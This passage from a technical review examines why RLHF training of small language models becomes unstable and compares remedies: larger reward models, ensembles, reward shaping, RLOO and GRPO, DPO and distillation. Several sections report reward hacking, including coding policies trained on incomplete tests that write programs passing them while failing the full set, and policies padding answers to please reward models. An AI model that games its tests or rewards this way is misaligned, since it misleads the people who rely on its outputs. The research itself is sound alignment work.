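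$$r(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. The policy's own log-ratios can then replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

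A gap of three points requires the log-ratios of the two answers to differ by 60 nats at β = 0.05, but by only 6 at β = 0.5. A low β therefore moves the policy much further. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the policy can make both answers less likely and shift probability to text that appears in no comparison.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. At the same values of β, the 1B model moved much further from the reference policy than the larger models, won fewer comparisons, and began to overoptimise almost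 immediately. The 6.9B model overoptimised less, and with IPO it did so little or not at all.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well an answer's length alone could predict the log-ratio between the trained and reference policies. Length explained much more of the variation at 1B than at the two larger sizes. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features such as length, which can cause errors on unfamiliar text.

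The size effect is clear and holds under three loss functions, but the experiment doesn't separate the policy's size from the reward model's. In DPO, the policy's log-ratios act as the reward model, so shrinking the policy also shrinks the reward model. The experiment therefore resembles Huang and colleagues' matched runs more than Gao and colleagues' test. DPO also trains on a fixed set of answers and never scores the policy's current outputs, so its failures may not carry over to PPO.

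In online DPO, which Raychev and colleagues used for story-writing, a separate reward model ranks the policy's newest answers for the DPO loss, so researchers can vary the sizes of the policy and the reward model separately. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used online DPO to test how well policies of different sizes tolerate stale data, meaning answers written by an earlier version of the policy.

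The policy generated enough answers for *N* updates at a time, with *N* between 1 and 64. Each update used 512 answers, and a run had 256 updates. At *N* = 64, the policy wrote about 33,000 answers at once and generated only four such batches per run. A 410-million-parameter reward model supplied the training reward, and a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold ratings.

With a 410M-parameter policy, the runs at *N* = 16 and *N* = 32 ended far from the best trade-off between win rate and drift, whereas with a 2.8B policy even the run at *N* = 64 stayed close to it. Enlarging the reward model while keeping the policy at 410M gave the same win rate for less drift but did not make training more tolerant of stale data.

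Stale data harms a larger policy less, at least with online DPO. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested PPO only at 410 million parameters, so it is unclear whether a larger policy would help PPO in the same way. At that size, PPO did best when every update used fresh answers, lost little at *N* = 2, and got much worse as *N* grew further. Stale data slowed PPO's progress but left the trade-off between win rate and drift unchanged. In Song and colleagues' GRPO experiments, which also used stale data, the 1B and 3B policies collapsed at exactly the same points.

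### Larger policies can exploit a reward more

There is also a good argument that small policies should be safer, since exploiting a flawed reward can take skill and a weak policy may never learn to do it.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the effect of policy size in simulated traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. For five of the nine, training led to policies with a low true reward, and larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

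In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the motorway, but left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

All four sudden drops occurred in tasks trained with PPO, which makes the study more relevant than its subject suggests. But Pan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, while a language model can already write when RLHF begins. They also enlarged the policy and the value network together, so better value estimates may have helped the larger policies exploit the reward. The effect was also absent in one version of the Atari game, where larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward because surviving longer improved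 both.

A similar pattern appears in language models that write code. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on programming problems, rewarding them for passing a deliberately incomplete set of tests. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on these tests and less than 0.1 on the full set. With the same flawed reward and training budget, hacks made up 8% of the 1.5B model's programs at the end of training, 48% of the 7B model's and 65% of the 14B model's. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families had hack rates between 45% and 50%, so the result does not seem specific to Qwen.

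The flaws in this reward were hard to exploit without understanding how the tests worked. A policy can often exploit errors in a learned reward model without such understanding. If the reward model overrates long answers, any policy can write longer ones, and the 1B policies of Huang and colleagues needed little skill to leave out the spaces between words. Being small probably keeps a policy from finding exploits that require planning or expertise, but not from exploiting the cruder errors that cause most trouble in small-scale RLHF.

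*SpecBench* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It gives coding agents visible tests, then checks their programs on hidden ones, and measures reward hacking by the gap between the two scores. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, so their gap was larger, though even the strongest models had one. But a weak model may fail the hidden tests because it is bad at programming, not because it exploited the visible tests, and the gap doesn't show which. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* is more informative here because it trained each model on the flawed reward and checked for near-total failure on the real task.

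In the newest size comparison with a learned reward, Raychev and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories. They used online DPO for about 460 steps and kept the judge at 4 billion parameters. They trained each policy once with a judge that gave only a verdict and once with a judge that reasoned first. The table lists the highest gold rating each policy reached with each judge.

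| Policy | Lead of the verdict-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval | Peak with the reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 | Near the end |
| 1.7B | 113 | 43 to 176 | Near the end |
| 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | About step 320 |
| 8B | 302 | 158 to 573 | About step 130 |

With the verdict-only judge, larger policies did better. With the reasoning judge, the 8B policy reached the highest peak of the four but began to decline less than a third of the way through training, while the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end. One explanation is that the reasoning judge has weaknesses that a more capable policy finds sooner. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed them, because the reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges on a fixed test set at every size.

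Raychev and colleagues stop short of claiming that this happened. Each setting had only one training run, so the intervals reflect uncertainty in the ratings but not variation between runs. The gold judge also gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges. When a different, larger judge compared the best outputs of the two 4B policies, it preferred the policy trained with the verdict-only judge in 17 of 40 cases, whereas the gold ratings implied a win rate of about 68%. The early decline of the 8B policy is harder to explain this way because it was measured within a single run.

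### What else changes with size

None of these experiments on language models changes the size of the policy and nothing else. The table lists what else changed with it.

| Experiment | Policy sizes | Training | Also changed with policy size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 52B reward model | 13M to 52B | PPO | Starting fluency, learning rate, fit with the preference data |
| Bai and colleagues, matched reward models | 13M to 52B | PPO | The same, plus the reward model |
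| Huang and colleagues | 1B to 6.9B | PPO | Starting fluency, reward model, value model |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | PPO | Starting fluency |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 1B to 6.9B | DPO, IPO, SLiC | Starting fluency, implicit reward |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | 410M to 2.8B | Online DPO | Starting fluency |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B to 8B | Online DPO | Starting fluency |
| Beigi and colleagues | 1.5B to 14B | GRPO | Starting fluency, programming skill |

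The reward model's effect is the easiest to isolate, because several groups have varied only its size. Gao and colleagues did so with a 1.2B policy, Noukhovitch and colleagues with a 410M one, and Wang and colleagues with a 7B one. In all three, larger reward models led to less overoptimisation or less gaming of length. The benefit may depend on the task. When Wang and colleagues moved from a 7B to a 72B reward model, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose by about 3%, while results on code changed by less than 1%. When a small policy and a small reward model fail together, the reward model is therefore the first thing to suspect.

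The effect of the value model's size is harder to assess. In PPO the value model often shrinks along with the policy, and a small one may predict rewards less accurately, which would make the advantages noisier. That could explain why small policies were unstable under PPO in Bai and colleagues' runs even with a good reward model. But no experiment in the table varies the value model's size alone, and DPO and GRPO have no value model, so their results can't show whether its size matters.

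The choice of learning rate can bias the comparison in either direction. With AdamW, the learning rate largely sets how far each weight moves, and a larger model has more weights contributing to each output, so the same rate tends to change its outputs more. Using one rate for all sizes may therefore change large policies more than small ones, which may partly explain why the 8B story-writing policy peaked so early. Scaling the rate with the pretraining rate, as Bai and colleagues did, may instead change small policies more. A fair comparison would tune the rate separately for each size, or at least check that the policies move away from the reference policy at similar speeds.

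Starting fluency varied with size in every experiment, because larger models write better before RLHF begins. Haque and colleagues' comparisons between model families suggest that fluency may matter more than parameter count, but their evidence was thin. A stronger test would compare a small model with a larger one that is no more fluent. Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, so one could take an early 2.8B checkpoint that predicts text about as well as the finished 410M model. Both would then get the same supervised fine-tuning and be trained with PPO against the same reward model. If they became unstable equally often, fluency would be the likelier cause, and a team with a fixed parameter budget could expect to gain from better pretraining. If the 2.8B model were clearly more stable, size itself would matter.

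## Methods that make small-model training more stable

A team can start fixing an unstable run without knowing whether the model's small size caused the instability. Most remedies target only one fault, such as a misleading reward or poor value estimates, so the right choice depends on how the run is failing.

### A larger reward model

The reward model is used only during training, so it can be much larger than the policy without making the finished model slower or more expensive to run. Ouyang and colleagues trained every policy with a 6B reward model and a 6B value model. With their 1.3B policy, these two networks held more than 80% of the parameters in the training loop. Labellers preferred the resulting models to GPT-3 at every size, but the 1.3B model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size on a test of truthfulness.

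Ouyang and colleagues chose 6B reward models over 175B ones. The 175B models could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was unstable, which made them a worse starting point for the value model. In preliminary tests, the 6B models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

A team with limited memory should probably enlarge the reward model before the value model, because a frozen network needs much less memory than one being trained. It is also safer to choose a reward model from the policy's own family, because *RewardBench 2* found problems when the two were mismatched. The 6B reward model and the policies here all came from GPT-3.

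A simple change to how the training data is batched can also help. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, and nine answers give 36 comparisons. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model saw each answer up to eight times in one pass and overfitted. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same batch stopped the overfitting and greatly improved validation accuracy.

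### Several reward models instead of one

If reward models make different mistakes, a policy that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores of an ensemble of *k* reward models. The first takes the mean and the second takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

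$$R(x,y) = \bar{r}(x,y) - c\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar{r}(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here *r̄* is the mean score and *c* sets the size of the penalty. The table shows the three rules applied to invented scores, with *c* = 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Fools one model | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 5.0 | 1.40 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
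| Fools all five | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

The mean still ranks the answer that one model scores too highly above the good answer, while the other two rules do not. The penalty has to be large enough to prevent this, because with *c* = 0.1 the overrated answer would score 1.08 and again rank above the good one.

Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4B Pythia policy with PPO, using ensembles of five reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. The models in each ensemble had the same pretrained backbone and training data and differed only in their random seeds. A 7B reward model served as the gold standard and labelled the comparisons. To simulate disagreement between people, they flipped a quarter of the labels in some experiments.

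Without a KL penalty, the lowest-score and disagreement rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it in the 44M experiments without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of β = 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and that penalty lowered the gold reward. Ensembles also helped when each reward model was nearly as large as the policy. Four members did about as well as five, and three did noticeably worse.

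An ensemble of five 44M reward models takes little memory, but five 1.3B models take as much as one 6.5B model, which may be the better choice if a good one is available. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a smaller design, with one 1.3B backbone and three output layers that each give a score. With a 1.3B policy, it reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate reward models. However, its scores all depend on the same internal features, which limits how much they can disagree. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted exploitation better than ensembles of output layers.

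Combining scores from different reward models also requires a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not set. If one model scores two answers 1 and 2 while another scores them 11 and 12, the lowest score for each answer always comes from the first model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

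*Helping or Herding?* reports less encouraging results than those of Coste and colleagues. The study used T5 models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, pretraining each size from five random seeds and fine-tuning each pretrained model five times. This gave 25 reward models per size and task. On ordinary test pairs, models of the same size had almost the same accuracy. But when two summarisation reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

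This diversity makes ensembles more useful. In best-of-*n* tests on summaries with 3B reward models, outputs chosen by a single model beat the SFT outputs 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and those whose members also differed in pretraining raised it to 90%. Under PPO, the gold reward fell most often with single reward models and least often with the more diverse ensembles, where it fell only with the smallest models. Few teams can pretrain five models. Others could build reward models on several open model families, which might give similar diversity, though neither paper tested this.

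Even the diverse ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake, as in the last row of the table. In the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data but roughly half of the model's answers after PPO. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong. The reward models had all learned from the same preferences and extrapolated them in the same direction, so their agreement was not evidence that the scores were right.

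### Limiting how much a high score can earn

Reward shaping leaves the reward model alone and changes how its score enters training. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR). For each prompt, the reference policy also writes an answer, and the shaped reward depends on how far the policy's answer outscores it:

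$$r_{\text{shaped}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The reward is the reward model's estimate, under the Bradley–Terry formula, of the probability that people prefer the new answer to the reference answer. It is 0.50 when the two answers score equally and 0.73 when the new answer leads by one point. Increasing the lead from three points to six adds only 0.045, so the policy gains little from pursuing extreme scores.

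Fu and colleagues ran PPO on Gemma2-2B with a reward model of the same size that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each policy's answers to the SFT model's, with a correction for length.

| Reward used by PPO | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 50% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Rescaled by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
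| Limited to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Rescaling by the running mean and standard deviation is close to the reward whitening in Haque and colleagues' runs, and here it gave no protection. Limiting the score didn't help either when the limits moved with the policy. One likely reason is that the running mean rises with the policy's scores, so the policy keeps gaining reward by scoring higher. PAR compares each answer with one from a frozen model, so its baseline stays fixed.

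PAR also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward without changing β. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so it shrinks small differences in score at least fourfold, and by a factor of about 22 at a three-point lead. All the runs in the table used a β of only 0.005. In a separate test with unshaped rewards, Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Some of PAR's advantage may therefore come from the stronger penalty, and it would be fairer to compare the methods with β tuned for each.

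In theory, a bounded reward limits how much a reward error can distort the policy. With an unbounded reward, a large enough error can outweigh the KL penalty at any β. With PAR, the rewards of two responses can differ by at most one point, so a bad response with a starting probability of *e*⁻²⁰ can't dominate the optimal policy if β is above 0.05. This guarantee no longer holds at β = 0.005, where the runs probably stayed stable because further exploitation added so little reward.

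PAR mainly lengthened the period in which training could safely stop. It kept its win rate through a second pass over the data, while the win rates of the two next-best methods fell, but it hardly improved the best checkpoint of a run. PAR also depends on the reward model being right about moderate leads, so a reward model that misranks ordinary answers will still push the policy toward worse answers. The implied preferences matched the judge's up to about 80%, which is a lead of 1.4 points, and became unreliable above that.

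### Better value estimates, or none

Some value-model problems have simple fixes. One is to pair a small policy with a larger value model, which can give better estimates, as Ouyang and colleagues did with a 1.3B policy and a 6B value model. Another is to train at higher precision. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that PPO could collapse at low precision because the value model failed to fit accurately, so its PPO runs used 32-bit numbers.

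A more radical option is to remove the value model. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples *K* answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the estimate right on average. GRPO instead subtracts the whole group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The table shows both calculations for four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8, taken from a coding example in Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024).

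| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Average of the other three | 5.00 | 4.67 | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| RLOO advantage | −4.00 | −2.67 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| GRPO advantage | −1.10 | −0.73 | 0.37 | 1.46 |

Lambert shows that the GRPO and RLOO advantages would differ only by a constant factor, here 4/3, if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation. The division matters when the rewards are close together. If they were 3.97, 3.98, 4.01 and 4.04, the RLOO advantages would be a hundred times smaller, but the GRPO advantages would be unchanged. GRPO would update the policy just as strongly, even though the differences may be noise in the reward model. RLOO therefore looks safer with a learned reward model of limited accuracy.

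Both methods give every token in an answer the same advantage, whether or not it helped. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this matters less than it seems. Researchers designed PPO for policies that start out random, where noisy updates can be destructive. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so the noise is easier to tolerate than the bias from a value model.

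"Back to Basics" found that in PPO runs on 7B Llama models, reward was highest at λ = 1, which avoids bias from the learned value function, and fell steadily as λ decreased. Zheng and colleagues had preferred λ = 0.9 at the same model size, so the best value isn't universal. In the "Back to Basics" experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of each batch on average, and removing it made little difference. Across the paper's Llama and Pythia models, plain REINFORCE had a win rate 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points higher than PPO's, and RLOO beat both PPO and DPO.

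The argument for RLOO depends on a strong starting policy. A very small model that has not reliably learned basic grammar spreads its probability more widely, which brings back some of the noise that PPO was meant to reduce. RLOO can work at 1 billion parameters. Using the Pythia-1B SFT and reward models of Huang and colleagues, Hugging Face found that RLOO raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 21.3% to 40.1%, with GPT-4 as judge. Training was twice as fast as with PPO and used 50 to 70% less GPU memory, depending on model size.

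Fu and colleagues' experiments on Gemma2-2B also suggest that the value model contributes to instability. When they trained on conversations with an unshaped reward, PPO began to overoptimise after about 10,000 steps, and A2C, an older method that also uses a value model, collapsed. GRPO stayed stable, with only a slight gap between reward and win rate near the end. However, the GRPO run covered 20% of the training data, while the other two covered half, so there was less time for instability to appear.

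Removing the value model can make numerical errors worse. In bfloat16, log-probabilities differ slightly between generation and training, and PPO's clipping then discards about 3% of the batch. Hugging Face's RLOO code applied clipping to whole answers, so the errors in all the tokens added up, and it discarded 20 to 40%. In one tutorial example, an answer of about ten tokens had an importance ratio of 12 before any update. The tutorial's simplified code also adds the log-ratio to the reward instead of subtracting β times the log-ratio, so copying that part into a real run would reward the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

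These methods still depend on the reward model, and GRPO can collapse on stale data, as Song and colleagues found with models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. One alternative is a method built for stale data, which Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues used in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* to train models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters. They report high accuracy even as the data became more stale.

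### Direct preference optimisation

DPO simplifies training further by removing the separate reward model and the need to sample during training. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to build language models that specialise in statistics, first tried GRPO, then switched to DPO, citing GRPO's instability and complexity.

No method consistently wins in comparisons of small models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained two 3B models with PPO, GRPO, DPO and other direct methods. The table's scores are averages over eight kinds of task. ORPO and SimPO are direct methods that need no reference policy.

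| Training | SmolLM-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.84 | 6.33 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 |

PPO was the only method in the table to improve on the base model with SmolLM-3B, but it made Llama-3.2-3B slightly worse. SimPO came last on SmolLM-3B and first on Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the differences are small enough that another random seed might change the order. The exception is ORPO, a simpler method than PPO, which sharply lowered Llama-3.2-3B's scores on every kind of task.

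Fu and colleagues also compared DPO with reinforcement learning, using GPT-5-nano as judge. On Gemma2-2B, DPO finished behind PPO with PAR and slightly behind GRPO. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO won 81% of comparisons with PAR and 84% without it, against about 77% for DPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO won about 74%, against 62% for GRPO with PAR and 52% without it. The test sets had at most 256 prompts, so only the gap on Llama-3.1-8B is clearly larger than the sampling error. These results give no reason to think that DPO has a special advantage on small models.

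Settings from larger models may also be wrong for small ones. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) tested direct methods on SmolLM2 models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. It reports that the best settings could be very different from those at 7 to 8 billion parameters, so every method needed retuning. The ranking of the methods also changed with size. Methods that used ratings of the answers, which show how much better one answer is than the other, had a larger advantage than at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO uses only which answer was preferred, so it treats narrow and clear preferences alike.

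The data may matter more than the algorithm. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, cites a comparison in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a co-author of that comparison writes that the choice between popular datasets usually affects results more than the choice of algorithm. According to the review, training with PPO costs four to eight times as much as training with DPO. A team with a small budget would probably gain more by spending that difference on better data.

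The 1B runs of Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO also overoptimises. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) counters this with a loss term that keeps familiar answers likely, a length penalty, and a way to discount labels that look wrong. Like PPO, DPO still needs early stopping and checks by an outside judge.

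### Learning from a larger aligned model

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one that has already been through RLHF. The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's answers. A closer imitation has the small model write its own answers and then minimises the KL divergence between its token probabilities and the teacher's:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big]$$

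Distillation from a teacher model gives feedback on every token, so it doesn't need to spread one score across a whole answer. If the small model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the penalty for that token is 1.6 nats. The method needs neither a reward model nor a value model, but the small model and the teacher must use the same tokenizer.

This kind of distillation is also closely related to RLHF, where maximising the KL-penalised objective means minimising the KL divergence from the ideal policy. If the teacher had reached its ideal policy, imitating it would be equivalent to maximising the teacher's reward, with a KL penalty measured from the teacher's starting model. Real teachers only approximate that policy, but the student still inherits the effects of flaws in the teacher's reward model. If the teacher learned to pad its answers because its reward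 model overrated length, the student will learn to pad too. A student with too little capacity to copy the teacher will also fail to reproduce some of the teacher's abilities.

Distillation can replace PPO or come before it, but distilling first doesn't make PPO reliable. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.4B policy on 10,000 answers from a larger OpenAI model, and it still overoptimised against a single reward model. Bai and colleagues also found their small policies hard to stabilise, even after training them to imitate a 52B model. Distilling first helps the policy write sensible answers but can't correct errors in the reward.

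### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, which removes the learned reward model and its errors. The check still has to be thorough, since even a 1.5B model learned to exploit incomplete tests in work by Beigi and colleagues. Training can still collapse when the reward is correct, as it did in runs by Song and colleagues.

Small models face another difficulty here. RLOO and GRPO learn only from prompts on which some answers succeed and others fail. If the policy solves a problem with probability *q*, the chance that a group of *K* answers contains both is

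$$1 - q^K - (1-q)^K$$

If each answer is sampled independently and has probability *q* of being correct, the chance that at least one of eight is correct is 94% when *q* is 0.3, but only 15% when *q* is 0.02. A weak policy therefore wastes most of its samples on hard problems, and training may appear to have no effect. Easier problems or a better starting policy usually help more than a different algorithm.

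GRPO's division by the standard deviation is more useful with exact rewards than with a noisy reward model. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 1 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO, so GRPO gives the rare success more weight. Lambert notes that the model may learn the most from such prompts. The division also gives more weight to problems that the policy nearly always solves, because a single failure in eight gets an equally large negative advantage.

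A program cannot check most of what people want from RLHF, such as a clear summary or a tactful reply, so programmed rewards can replace a learned reward model only on some tasks.

### Finding the cause

The checks below take little time compared with another training run. Software faults are worth ruling out first because they can produce the same symptoms as most of the other problems.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First check |
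|---|---|---|
| KL divergence is exactly zero and reward is flat | The policy's weights are frozen | Compare the weights before and after one update |
| Importance ratios differ from 1 before the first update | Low precision, dropout, or mismatched generation code | Repeat one batch in 32-bit with dropout off |
| Average KL estimate stays negative | Sampling and scoring use different probabilities | Compare the temperature and other sampling settings |
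| Answers run to the length limit | The model never learned to stop | See whether fine-tuning used the end-of-text token as padding |
| Reward rises while an outside judge's ratings fall | The policy is exploiting the reward model | Read random samples and track length and formatting |
| Reward drops suddenly as the value model's loss jumps | Poor value estimates or an oversized update | Restart from an earlier checkpoint, with and without a fresh value model |
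| KL divergence grows but reward stays flat | Noisy advantages | Compare the value model's predictions with the actual rewards |
| Programmed reward stays near zero | The problems are too hard for the policy | Count the groups that contain both right and wrong answers |
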